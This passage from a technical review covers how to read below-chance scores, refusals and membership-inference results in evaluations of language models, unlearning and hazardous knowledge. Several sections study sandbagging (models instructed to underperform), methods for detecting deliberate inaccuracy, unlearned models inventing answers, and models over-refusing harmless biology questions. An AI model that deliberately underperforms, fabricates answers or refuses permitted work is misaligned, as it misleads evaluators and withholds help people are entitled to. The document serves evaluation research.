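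The preregistered test on individual questions was ambiguous by Cacioli's own rule. He had planned to conclude that position drove the answers if Llama kept the same letter on more than half of the questions after rotation. It kept the same letter on 37.3%, switched letters to keep the same content on 19.7%, and did neither on 43.0%. A repeat with some randomness in the model's output was no clearer. Cacioli instead bases his conclusion on the share of answers that went to each letter, which stayed stable. He argues that his 50% threshold was a mistake because changing the content can change an individual answer even in a model that strongly prefers certain letters.

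The letter shares show a strong position habit, but Llama was still using what it knew. With the right answers spread evenly over ten letters, a habit unrelated to content would score 10%, but Llama scored 21.7% in the original order. If E is right on a tenth of the rotated questions, Llama also chose E more often when E was right (72%) than when E was wrong (about 47%). Treated as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, these give a d' of about 0.6.

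Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, used a second check for whether a model still responds to content. He compared each model's answers when told to do badly with its ordinary answers to the same questions. If the model still does better on the questions it normally gets right, the content is still affecting its answers. He measured this as the correlation between a question's difficulty and the model's success on it, which is negative when content matters in the usual way. When told to underperform, Llama-3-8B gave the same letter on half of the questions, yet the correlation was −0.37. A tester who discarded the answers because of the letter pattern would have lost evidence of knowledge.

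One of his more complicated instructions made Llama-3-8B choose the same letter almost every time. It answered with the letter I on 99.9% of the questions and scored 9.9%, almost exactly chance for ten options. It also answered I every time the prompt contained no question. The difficulty correlation was slightly positive (0.07), which the position of the right answers alone could explain. A model that always answers I succeeds only when I is right, and under ordinary instructions Llama's accuracy was a little lower when the right answer came late in the list. Weak avoidance could also produce a small positive correlation, since a model that avoids answers it knows would do worst on its easiest questions.

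All three studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters, run at reduced numerical precision and given explicit instructions. Larger models that follow instructions more precisely might avoid right answers directly, and the clinical argument would then work better. The difficulty check also requires a comparison set of ordinary answers, which an outside auditor may not have.

Another approach is to look for improbable patterns across questions, such as failing easy ones while passing hard ones, using what psychologists call person-fit statistics. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) set one of these statistics to flag 10% of ordinary models. It flagged 80% to 100% of runs in which a model changed its behaviour on some items but not others, but only 35% of runs in which it changed its behaviour on all of them. The items tested whether models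 refused harmful requests, so these rates may not carry over to tests of knowledge.

### Unlearned models that do worse than guessing

Unlearned models can also score below chance without being told to underperform. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, found this on harmless questions that the models should have been able to answer. In questions from MMLU, they replaced one randomly chosen wrong option with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, a term that appears often in the texts developers use for unlearning on WMDP. They removed questions containing "except" or "not" because the new option might have been correct for those.

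The change should have made the questions slightly easier, because the new option was usually out of place. Accuracy did generally rise for the original Zephyr-7B, but it fell by about 28 points across MMLU, to near chance, for a version unlearned with RMU, the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP. A version trained further to make the unlearning more robust scored below chance in every category that Thaker and colleagues tested.

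Hidden knowledge is a poor explanation here, since the questions were harmless and the unlearned models did much better on the original versions. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives a better explanation. Methods such as RMU train a model to turn its internal representation of hazardous text into something close to noise. A term from the forget set can then cause the same disruption when it appears in a harmless question, so the model gives a wrong or meaningless answer.

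Disruption alone should bring a score down to about 25%. To score lower, the model has to favour wrong options systematically. It might have favoured the virus name, which was always wrong, or a letter that was right less often than the others. Counting how often it chose each option would separate these explanations. Avoiding the virus name can't explain the low score, because a model that did so and guessed among the other options would score 33%.

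It can be hard to tell general damage from targeted forgetting by looking only at the forget set. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a version of Zephyr-7B made by gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forget set less probable. A short round of extra training raised its accuracy on the forget questions by 17 points, but also raised its general accuracy from 26% to 55%. The extra training had partly repaired a broken model, so the 17-point gain is weak evidence that the targeted knowledge had survived.

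*Compared to What?* (2026) shows another way a score can be too low. It compares the log-probability that unlearned models give the true answer with the log-probability from a reference model that never learned the facts. On GPT-2, the reference averaged −9 nats, or a probability of about 1 in 8,000. Two models unlearned with a method called NPO averaged −33 nats (about 1 in 200 trillion) and −36 nats. Never having learned where someone lives would not explain a model giving the true city such a low probability.

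Unlearning had therefore pushed the answer well below the level expected from ignorance, but this doesn't settle whether the fact survived inside the model. The researchers also built models whose lower layers kept the facts while the upper layers suppressed the answers, and these averaged −46 and −28 nats. The NPO models fall between those two values, so their output looks the same as that of models known to have kept the facts. But NPO might produce the same numbers by training directly against the answer, without leaving the fact anywhere else in the model. The low probability itself also gives information about the true answer, since NPO trained against only that answer.

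### Answers that run against the truth

In Laubrock's study of human and AI texts, some models got not just their final choices but also their graded preferences backwards. After its assistant training, Qwen3-8B judged German newspaper texts with a d' of −1.01, which means that in about three of every four pairs of one human and one AI text, it preferred the answer "AI" more strongly for the human text. A general tendency to answer "human" can't cause this. An AUC below 0.5 in a privacy test is puzzling for the same reason.

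Laubrock also trained linear probes on the internal activations of the models he tested, and the probes separated the newspaper texts with a d' between 1.65 and 3.14 across models. His other experiments point to simpler causes of Qwen's below-chance score than the one the clinical argument would suggest, that Qwen recognised the AI texts and gave the opposite answer on purpose.

In one experiment, Laubrock trained the base version of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, on conversations that included about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. The model became almost perfect on other news texts from the same source (a d' of 4.28) but had a d' of −0.58 on short chat messages. It had learned cues that work for news, some of which indicate the opposite answer in chats. Laubrock found the same reversal in a simple word-counting classifier, which has no hidden knowledge to conceal. Trained on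 the news texts, it had a d' of −0.53 on the chats. A model that isn't hiding knowledge can therefore score reliably below chance by using cues that are valid elsewhere.

His test of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", is closer to a test of factual knowledge. A probe on the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B separated true from false statements perfectly, but the model's own answers had a d' of −0.88. When the statement came before the question, d' fell to −2.13, which means the false statement scored as truer than the true one in about 93% of pairs.

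The most likely explanation is that the model ignored the word "not". Laubrock trained a second probe on plain statements, such as that Bokaro is in India, and applied it to the negated ones. It separated true from false the wrong way round, as if it responded only to whether the city was in the country. He didn't check whether the model's answers matched this probe's output on each statement. Training on example dialogues then raised the d' of the answers to the highest value the test could give, while the first probe stayed at its maximum throughout.

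In the negation test, the model that scored low did hold the relevant information, so the clinical argument would have correctly inferred that the model had access to it but wrongly inferred that the model was avoiding the right answers. The authorship test provides less evidence about stored knowledge, because the model can draw on the text it has just read. On the chats, word counts separated human from AI texts at least as well as the probes did. A probe also shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it when it answers.

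### Which readings each check rules out

A tester who finds a score below chance can test the competing explanations one at a time:

| Explanation | Check | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | Binomial test on independent questions | A guesser would almost never score this low |
| A preference for certain letters | Letter counts, and every question in every rotation | The average over all rotations is still below chance |
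| Misleading options | The same questions put to a model that never learned the material | That model scores at chance or above |
| Damage from unlearning | Harmless questions, with and without terms from the forget set | The model does as well on both as it did before unlearning |
| Misreading the question | Plain and negated wordings of the same facts | The score is below chance on both |
| No access to the answer | Probes or answer probabilities, tested on new questions | They separate right from wrong answers |

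A model that always picks D scores exactly 25% when its score is averaged over every rotation of the answer options. Letter counts alone can't show that a model is answering only by position, since Llama favoured a few letters while still using some of its knowledge.

In the last check, probability scores can separate right answers from wrong ones in either direction. If the right answers consistently get lower probabilities, the model's outputs contain information about which answers are right, but the comparison with a model that never learned the material still has to rule out misleading options as the cause. As with Li and colleagues' probes, a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

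If a low score holds up after all six checks, the best remaining explanation is that the model avoids answers it can recognise. The score alone doesn't establish why, because unlearning can train a model to make a particular answer improbable, as in the NPO models, and an instruction to pick the least likely option has much the same effect on the score. To call the result sandbagging, a tester needs separate evidence about the model's instructions or training.

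## Refusals and cautious answering: when a model holds back

A model can also openly withhold what it knows, by refusing to answer or by saying that it doesn't know. Developers train models to refuse questions about dangerous subjects, so tests for hazardous knowledge produce many refusals. A refusal shows that the model won't answer under those conditions, but it doesn't show whether the model could answer.

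### How a refusal enters the score

Take an invented test of 100 four-option questions about rivers. A model answers 50 of them, 40 correctly, and refuses the other 50. Its score depends on what the tester does with the refusals:

| Treatment of refusals | Result |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 40% (40 of 100) |
| Drop them | 80% (40 of 50) |
| Give them their own category | 40% right, 10% wrong, 50% refused |

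On a four-option test, 40% corresponds to a d' of about 0.5 and 80% to about 1.9. Counting refusals as wrong assumes the model knows none of the answers it withheld. Dropping them assumes it would do as well on the refused questions as on the ones it answered. If the tester could make the model answer everything and it got 30 of the refused questions right, its score would be 70%, which neither rule gives. The original answers show only that the full score would lie between 40% (every refused question wrong) and 90% (every refused question right).

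Excluding refused questions from the score is most misleading when the model refuses for reasons connected to the test. If it refuses when it is unsure, the remaining questions are mostly easy ones, which raises its score. The score reflects its knowledge of harmless questions if it refuses the most hazardous ones.

The rule for scoring refusals can change which model ranks first. SecureBio, which tests models' biology skills, gave an unreleased model a test of practical laboratory techniques. The model refused no questions and scored 56.2%. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half the questions but did better on those it answered, so SecureBio named it as the only model to exceed that score. If refusals had counted as wrong, Opus 4 could not have reached 50%.

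A tester can also add "I don't know" as an extra option, which lets the model decline within the format. Adding it to a four-option question lowers the score expected from random guessing from 25% to 20%, and a model that always picks "I don't know" scores 0% regardless of what it knows.

Tests of willingness to help with harmful requests have the opposite problem, because an ignorant model can look cautious. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,000 hazardous requests in six scientific fields for *SoSBENCH* and counted how often models gave answers that broke safety policies. DeepSeek-R1 did so 84.9% of the time and GPT-4.1 50.3%. The researchers had first screened the requests on three small models with weak safety training. They excluded any term for which none of the three gave a harmful answer, reasoning that a stronger model would probably refuse or lack the knowledge. This screening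 makes it less likely that GPT-4.1's lower rate reflects ignorance, but doesn't rule it out, because a response can break a policy without being accurate.

### System prompts and the readiness to refuse

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under 72 system prompts. The prompts came from eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had prompts at three levels of detail, with three wordings at each level.

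The full set for measuring refusals had 600 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones. A refused unsafe request counts as a hit and a refused safe one as a false alarm, so a lower criterion means the model refuses more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth report the size of each effect as partial η², the share of the variation in a measure that one factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. The choice of prompt family had a partial η² of 0.286 for the criterion and 0.080 for d'. The level of detail also mattered more for the criterion:

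| Models and requests | Prompt family: criterion | Prompt family: d' | Level of detail: criterion | Level of detail: d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models, all available requests | 0.286 | 0.080 | 0.188 | 0.014 |
| Ten open models, 850 requests | 0.360 | 0.063 | 0.260 | 0.002 |
| All 13 models, the same 28 requests | 0.215 | 0.060 | 0.098 | 0.013 |

The criterion was lower in all 13 models when prompts favoured refusing rather than answering, averaging 0.302 compared with 0.553. With a d' of 2.4, close to the average, this shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More detailed prompts lowered the criterion from 0.506 to 0.363, while d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

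Prompt family had a small but statistically significant effect on d'. Average d' ranged from 2.25 to 2.46 across families, and the direction of the differences varied by model. The models differed far more from each other, with average d' ranging from 0.98 to 4.08.

The top of that range is unreliable. Because of cost, the three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. Of the 28 that all 13 models shared, eight were unsafe, so each one changes the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. Gemini's 4.08 should not be ranked against the scores of models tested on 850 requests. The main result is more reliable, since it also appears in the ten open models and in the matched set.

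Labelling the responses was another source of error. Llama-3.1-8B classified each response without being given the request. A human rater checked 105 responses from the frontier models and agreed with the final label on 72. Most of the disagreements involved responses that declined a request but offered a safe alternative, which the analysis counts as non-refusals. It does the same with requests for clarification, which made up about a third of all responses in the wider study, roughly twice as many as refusals. In a knowledge test, a clarifying question gives the tester no more information about the answer than a refusal.

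Gupta and Tanwisuth warn that they did not directly measure whether models recognise harmful requests, because a model can recognise one and still comply. Their d' is an even less direct measure of hazardous knowledge. Their finding that a system prompt can change how often a model refuses is useful for knowledge testing. If the tester counts refusals as wrong, a prompt that increases refusals can lower the score even though the model's knowledge is the same.

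Models also refuse harmless questions in the same subject. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports a correlation of 0.91 across models between refusal rates on routine biology tasks and on tasks that testers wrote to seek dangerous help. The company concludes that the wording of a task triggers refusals. The correlation would also arise if models differed mainly in their criterion, since a model that refuses readily would refuse more tasks of both kinds.

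Some tests include both kinds of request to measure both rates. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models and includes 144 harmless biology prompts that a model should always answer. Another 149 prompts concern research with both beneficial and harmful uses. SecureBio wants models to refuse these for the public and answer them for verified researchers, so a refusal can be a hit or a false alarm depending on who is asking.

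Training can improve discrimination as well as move the criterion. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Moving the criterion alone would have improved one of these results and worsened the other.

### What a change in criterion implies about knowledge

Dong and colleagues used training to change the criterion of four models and measured it with their own test, FlipAct. In this test, a model judges whether using a tool is wise in a given situation. For example, a humidifier helps in a very dry room but does harm in a dangerously wet one. The model needs the same knowledge of humidifiers in both cases, and only the state of the room changes the answer. A fixed rule is used to calculate the right answer and how much the tool would help.

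Of 44 open models tested, 21 had a criterion that could be estimated well, and 18 of those said yes less often than the rule warranted. The typical model approved only about half of the helpful actions. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, which are the same size, fell on opposite sides of the neutral point. Such differences can be hidden when only accuracy is measured, as they were for gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini on the tool-calling benchmark.

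Training Qwen3-8B to imitate its steered copy moved its criterion on FlipAct from 2.33 to −2.11, from clearly reluctant to clearly permissive. Discrimination did not change significantly in any of the four models. A stricter test ruled out a sizeable change in two of them and was inconclusive for the other two. Accuracy rose by one to five points, because all four had started out too reluctant. Training on the correct answers instead raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points and changed both discrimination and the criterion.

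Even if a safety-trained model appears ignorant, a drop in the number of questions it answers is weak evidence that it has lost the knowledge. Pan and Wang's refusal rules, for example, reduce the number of answers without changing the model's weights.

A model that is reluctant to answer may also lack the knowledge. Twelve of the 44 models showed very little discrimination on FlipAct, and their shares of yes answers covered almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. FlipAct also concerns everyday tools, and much of the shift in answers on it was a preference for the word "Yes". Safety training is longer and more varied than this experiment, and it could change both knowledge and willingness to answer. To find out whether a particular model still has the knowledge, testers need either a measure that depends less on willingness, such as the probabilities the model gives to right and wrong answers,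 or a version of the model without refusal training.

### "I don't know" as a fifth option

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) added a fifth option to WMDP's biology questions, an apology for not knowing the answer. They tested Zephyr-7B before and after unlearning with RMU, which disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text, and with NPO, which makes that text less probable.

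| Model | Chose one of the four original options | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| After RMU | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| After NPO | 5.8% | 94.2% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that NPO had made the model forget too aggressively and that the model was avoiding the four original options. It often wrote gibberish when they asked for free-text answers. The unlearned models' responses don't necessarily show that they could detect gaps in their knowledge.

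The new option always came last, so a preference for the last position could produce the same result. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing "I don't know" with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California. A model that chooses the option for its meaning should rarely choose the replacement. These are their results for Llama-3-8B:

| Model | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence |
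|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.1% | 2.4% |
| After NPO | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| After SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 57.2% | 57.2% |

The original model responded to the meaning of the option, but the two unlearned models did not. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the answer positions in a further test, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7% of the time, both close to the 20% expected from guessing. This is strong evidence that the NPO model had appeared to admit ignorance because it tended to pick a particular answer position.

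Reisizadeh and colleagues found that the RMU version of Zephyr-7B chose "I don't know" 62.5% of the time, but Gu and colleagues report only 8.8% for the same combination of model, method and question set. The most obvious difference is the scoring. Gu and colleagues had the model choose a letter, while Reisizadeh and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options' full text. The "I don't know" option is an apology in ordinary English, and a model with disrupted processing of biology may assign it a higher probability than any technical phrase. If so, the 62.5% partly measures how natural the apology's wording is. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

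### Do unlearned models admit ignorance?

Gu and colleagues also asked the original Zephyr-7B and its RMU version about 1,200 of the biology questions without answer options. The original model refused or expressed uncertainty on 1.9% of them, and the RMU version on 1.4%. In a separate check, their automatic detector wrongly flagged 2.3% of ordinary answers as refusals, so the true rate could be zero for both models. When they asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks, the RMU model invented a description and the NPO model repeated meaningless symbols.

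The paper calls such behaviour dishonest, using a definition that includes making up answers in place of forgotten facts. The label is a reasonable warning to users, who may believe the invented answer, but the behaviour is not evidence of lying in the ordinary sense, which requires the model to have the true answer and give a false one. A model whose processing of the subject has broken down can produce a fluent false answer without having access to the true one.

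Developers can train models to say "I don't know", but that reply is then weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to reply this way to questions about the material it was meant to forget. Its refusal rate on open-ended questions rose from 5.9% to 15.0%, but its multiple-choice accuracy only fell from 71.1% to 70.7%, so it had kept nearly all the knowledge that the multiple-choice test measures.

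They also applied this training to the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, which then refused 63.4% of the open questions. When they asked the model whether it was really sure it didn't know, only 26.2% of all the questions still counted as refused. Their own method, ReVa, adjusts the model's internal activations towards a pattern associated with refusal. With ReVa, the model refused 60.9% of the questions at first and 45.4% after the follow-up.

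The follow-up is a yes/no test with no false items. The model had to answer only yes or no, and "yes" counted as standing by the refusal, so a model that says yes to everything would look perfectly consistent. In a longer test with reworded questions, which avoids some of this problem, ReVa's refusal rate fell from 64.0% in the first round to 25.5% in the fifth. Neither test measured how many of the later answers were correct. A model that stops refusing may have recovered the fact or started guessing, and ReVa's multiple-choice accuracy of about 31% makes guessing plausible.

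### How developers count refusals

OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its biology and chemistry tests, according to its GPT-6 Astra system card, as quoted in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI does this to get a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. On the invented river test, this rule gives a score of 90%.

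Counting refusals as correct gives an upper limit on what a model knows. This limit is useful for ruling out a dangerous level of knowledge, but it makes comparisons between models unreliable, since a model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of the tests, and some of its scores jumped. OpenAI attributes the jumps mostly to safety training rather than to greater ability.

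Reflection AI counts refusals as wrong on most of its biology knowledge tests, and the river model would score 40% under that rule. Two companies that tested the same model under these two rules could publish scores 50 points apart without either making a counting error.

Another approach is to remove the refusals before testing. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 5 with a helpful-only version, trained to follow instructions but without the usual training to refuse. On a test of running an online influence campaign, the helpful-only version remained well below the level needed to operate autonomously, while the fully trained model refused. Testing only the fully trained model would have left its ability unknown. This test measured skill rather than knowledge of facts, but the same comparison works for a knowledge test. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two versions have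 the same underlying abilities, and the extra training can change more than the model's willingness to answer.

Safeguards can hide an improvement in a model's capabilities. Anthropic found that, without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cybersecurity tests, but that the two performed about equally with safeguards in place.

One model is sometimes released as two products with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. A low biology score for Fable 5 would reflect what the public can get from it, but would be poor evidence of the underlying model's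 knowledge.

Developers also look for less obvious ways of holding back. According to the system card passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6, some of them from a helpful-only version. It had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and signs that Opus had considered either. This can catch a model that gives a partial answer or writes about withholding one, but a wrong answer with no visible sign of intent would still look like ignorance.

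*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and found that every developer's report was weak on detail about how testers drew out the model's abilities. Without that detail, a reader may be unable to tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the answers or because it declined to give them.

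## Testing for private data: membership inference and the ROC curve

A model that refuses to discuss a patient may still have been trained on that patient's file. If the model is built to diagnose one disease, anyone who can show that the file was in its training data learns something about the patient's health. Auditors test for this leak with membership inference, which uses a score from the model to classify records as seen or unseen in training.

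### From a loss to an ROC curve

The simplest score is the model's loss on a text. The tester computes −log p at each token, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and averages over the text. The loss is 0.69 if every token gets a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if every token gets 0.05. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so members (texts in the training data) tend to have lower losses than non-members.

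The tester picks a cut-off and labels every text with a lower loss "seen". Raising the cut-off past one text at a time traces the ROC curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random member has a lower loss than a random non-member.

The non-members have to resemble the members. If all the members date from 2022 and all the non-members from 2025, a test could separate them by the events they mention, even if the model had memorised nothing. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, avoided this by collecting BBC articles from after August 2023, which the base model could not have seen, and splitting them at random into three parts. They trained the model on two parts, one to be deleted later and one to be kept, and held out the third. Because the split was random, the held-out articles are matched non-members. An outside auditor of a finished model has no such split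 and must find comparable texts afterwards.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Current practice goes back to Carlini, Chien and colleagues' *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). They trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, so 25,000 images were members of the training set and 25,000 were not. The loss test correctly classified 60% of the images as members or non-members, which looks like a modest but real leak.

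They then looked at the images on which the test was most confident. Of the 1% with the lowest losses, only 48% were members, which is no better than random guessing. Of the 1% with the highest losses, every one was a non-member. The test could show that the model had not trained on certain images, but it could not identify members with any confidence. This is probably because some images are so easy that the model gives them a very low loss whether or not it trained on them.

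The ROC curve shows the same failure. The loss test did no better than chance at any false-alarm rate below 20%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which here means 25 non-members wrongly flagged as members, its hit rate was 0%.

Carlini and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical tests. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the first exposes one user in a thousand, while the second is useless in practice. The first test's AUC is also close to chance. If it picks out 0.1% of members and guesses on the rest, its AUC is 0.5005. (The paper gives about 51%, which seems too high.) More than half of a typical AUC comes from false-alarm rates above 50%, where nobody would act on the result.

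They therefore recommend reporting the hit rate at a fixed, very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and drawing the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes. False-alarm rates below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the width of an ordinary axis, but two-fifths of a logarithmic axis that runs from 0.001% to 100%.

The recommendation assumes that the worst case matters more than the average. That is right for a privacy audit, where exposing even a few people is a failure. A developer who wants to know how much a model has memorised overall can reasonably use the average.

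Carlini and colleagues also built a better test, LiRA, which allows for easy items. The tester trains many extra models, called shadow models, some with the item in their training data and some without. The tester then fits one normal curve to the item's losses in the first group and another to its losses in the second, and compares how well each curve explains the loss ℓ in the model under test:

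$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained on the item})}{p(\ell \mid \text{not trained on the item})}$$

Suppose two texts both have a loss of 1.5. Shadow models that trained on the first text have an average loss of 1.4 on it, and those that didn't average 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The likelihood ratio is about 20, which is strong evidence of membership. The second text is easier to predict, so its averages are 1.2 and 1.5, with the same standard deviation. Its ratio is about 0.3, so the same loss is now slight evidence of non-membership. A single cut-off on the loss would classify both texts the same way. At low false-alarm rates, LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier tests.

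### When members are rare

Precision, unlike the hit and false-alarm rates, depends on the share of records that are members, which auditors often don't know. Suppose a test has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 5,000 of 10,000 records are members, it flags 2,500 members and 500 non-members, so its precision is 83%. If only 100 are members, it flags 50 members and 990 non-members, so its precision is about 5%.

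The odds form of the calculation shows what would fix this:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{H}{FA}$$

where π is the share of members. With 1% members, the odds start at 1 to 99, so H has to be more than 99 times FA before a "seen" verdict is more likely right than wrong. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% at the same hit rate makes H/FA 500 and the precision 83% again. Even a hit rate of 10% would then give a precision of about 50%. Cutting false alarms is the only practical way to get there, because doubling a hit rate of 50% can at most double the ratio.

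An auditor with one suspicious record therefore needs an estimate of π for records of that kind, which the ROC curve can't provide.

### How many non-members a low false-alarm rate takes

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is hard to measure because it takes many non-members. If a test raises no false alarms on n independent non-members, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), so showing that it is below 0.1% takes around 3,000 non-members. CIFAR-10 has more than enough images for this, but many later studies don't have enough non-members.

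In *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested models that recognise the same person or vehicle across different cameras. One of their data sets, RegDB, compares 103 deleted people with 206 others, so 1% of the others is about two people and 0.1% is less than one. The many images of each person share a face, clothes and cameras, so they are not independent. The team therefore computed uncertainty by resampling people instead of images, which gives an AUC margin of about ±0.045 on RegDB and ±0.023 on the larger Market-1501 set.

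The same caution applies to text, because a thousand passages from one novel provide far fewer than a thousand independent tests of whether the model trained on similar novels.

### PrivLeak and the retrained reference

To compare an unlearned model with the retrained reference, Lee and colleagues use a score called PrivLeak:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}(\text{unlearned}) - \mathrm{AUC}(\text{retrained})}{\mathrm{AUC}(\text{retrained})}$$

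They report it as a percentage. Both AUCs measure how well a variant of the loss called Min-K% Prob separates the deleted texts from held-out ones. Min-K% Prob averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens in each text. The retrained reference scores 0% by definition, and they count any result from −5% to 5% as a pass.

The sign of PrivLeak is easy to get wrong. Lee and colleagues call the deleted texts the members, so the original model, which trained on them, should have an AUC near 1. But they report an AUC near 0 for it and a PrivLeak of −99.8 on the news articles. These numbers make sense only if the calculation treats the held-out texts as the positive class, so that the AUC is the chance that a held-out text looks more familiar to the model than a deleted one.

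On the news articles, the retrained reference had an AUC of 0.47, so a tester can turn any PrivLeak score back into an AUC. One version of NPO scored −95.8. Its AUC was therefore 0.47 × (1 − 0.958), or about 0.02. A deleted article still looked more familiar than a held-out one in 98% of pairs, and the model was under-unlearned. Another method, which raises the loss on deleted articles while training on the kept ones, scored 108.1. Its AUC was 0.47 × 2.081, or about 0.98. Now the deleted article looked *less* familiar in 98% of pairs, and the model was over-unlearned. (The results table in *MUSE* labels one score of 109.6 as under-unlearning, which contradicts the paper's own definition.)

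PrivLeak can exceed 100 because the reference is below 0.5. With a reference of 0.47, it ranges from −100 to about 113. Reversing the positive class changes the size of the scores as well as their sign. The reference becomes 0.53, the original model scores about +88 instead of −99.8, and the over-unlearned model scores about −96 instead of 108.1. Anyone who reimplements the measure should run it on the original model first. A strongly negative score means the choice of positive class matches the published convention.

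### An AUC on the wrong side of 0.5

Over-unlearning can reveal which texts were deleted, because it makes them unusually unfamiliar to the model. A tester can find them by reversing the usual rule, which looks for unusually familiar texts. Over-unlearning can look like extra privacy if the tester applies only the usual rule, since that will miss every deleted text. Reversing the rule turns an AUC of 0.02 into 0.98, so both values mean that the two groups are almost perfectly separated. The tester needs to know which rule to use, but knowing the unlearning method, or trying the test on a few texts of known status, would usually be enough.

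In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made PaLM 2, a Google language model, memorise 100 random strings and then tried to remove them. The strings were hardest to identify after two passes of unlearning. They became easier to identify from the third pass, and by the tenth they were as easy to identify as before unlearning began.

Large positive scores were still common in 2026. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) used a small language model to search for better unlearning methods, and *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) calculated a direct edit to the model's weights. Both papers print the same figures for older methods on MUSE's news articles, so those figures count as one set of measurements. The GradDiff figures may not be new measurements, because they are close to those of Lee and colleagues. The AUCs below assume the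 same reference of 0.47, and the knowledge scores measure overlap with the right answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | PrivLeak | Implied AUC | Knowledge of deleted articles | Knowledge of kept articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −98.71 | 0.01 | 62.93 | 54.31 |
| Retrained reference | 0 | 0.47 | 33.32 | 53.79 |
| GradDiff | 108.12 | 0.98 | 31.29 | 28.21 |
| NPO | 108.91 | 0.98 | 56.93 | 37.58 |
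| SimNPO | 72.93 | 0.81 | 44.84 | 39.65 |
| EvoMU | 4.38 | 0.49 | 51.24 | 47.98 |
| GROM | −3.80 | 0.45 | 24.01 | 26.37 |

The NPO model scored the deleted articles as less familiar than articles it had never seen, yet it answered questions about them almost as well as the original model. EvoMU passes the membership test but keeps much more knowledge of the deleted articles than the reference model has. In both rows, the membership score does not reflect how much the model still knows about the deleted articles. EvoMU's score may also be inflated, because its search tried 65 candidate methods per run and chose among them by benchmark results. GROM passes too, but it lost about half its knowledge of the articles it was supposed to keep.

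A model with a positive PrivLeak can still retain text that is easy to recover. Batorski and colleagues stored the SimNPO model at 4-bit precision, a common way to save memory. Its PrivLeak fell from 72.93 to −99.8, and its score for reproducing deleted articles word for word rose from 2 to 39, compared with 46 for the original model at the same precision. The GROM model's PrivLeak moved only from −3.8 to 0.5, and its word-for-word score fell slightly.

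Chen and colleagues found AUCs below 0.5 in image models, using the usual convention in which the original model has an AUC near 1. On Market-1501, an unlearning method called SSD scored 0.22, 0.28 and 0.31 on three membership tests, while retrained references scored 0.48 to 0.50. The SSD model could also still match images of the deleted people almost perfectly, with a retrieval score of 99.4 against 99.9 for the original. The retrieval score is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it looks, because such models are designed to recognise people they never trained on, and one retrained without the deleted people still scored 77.3.

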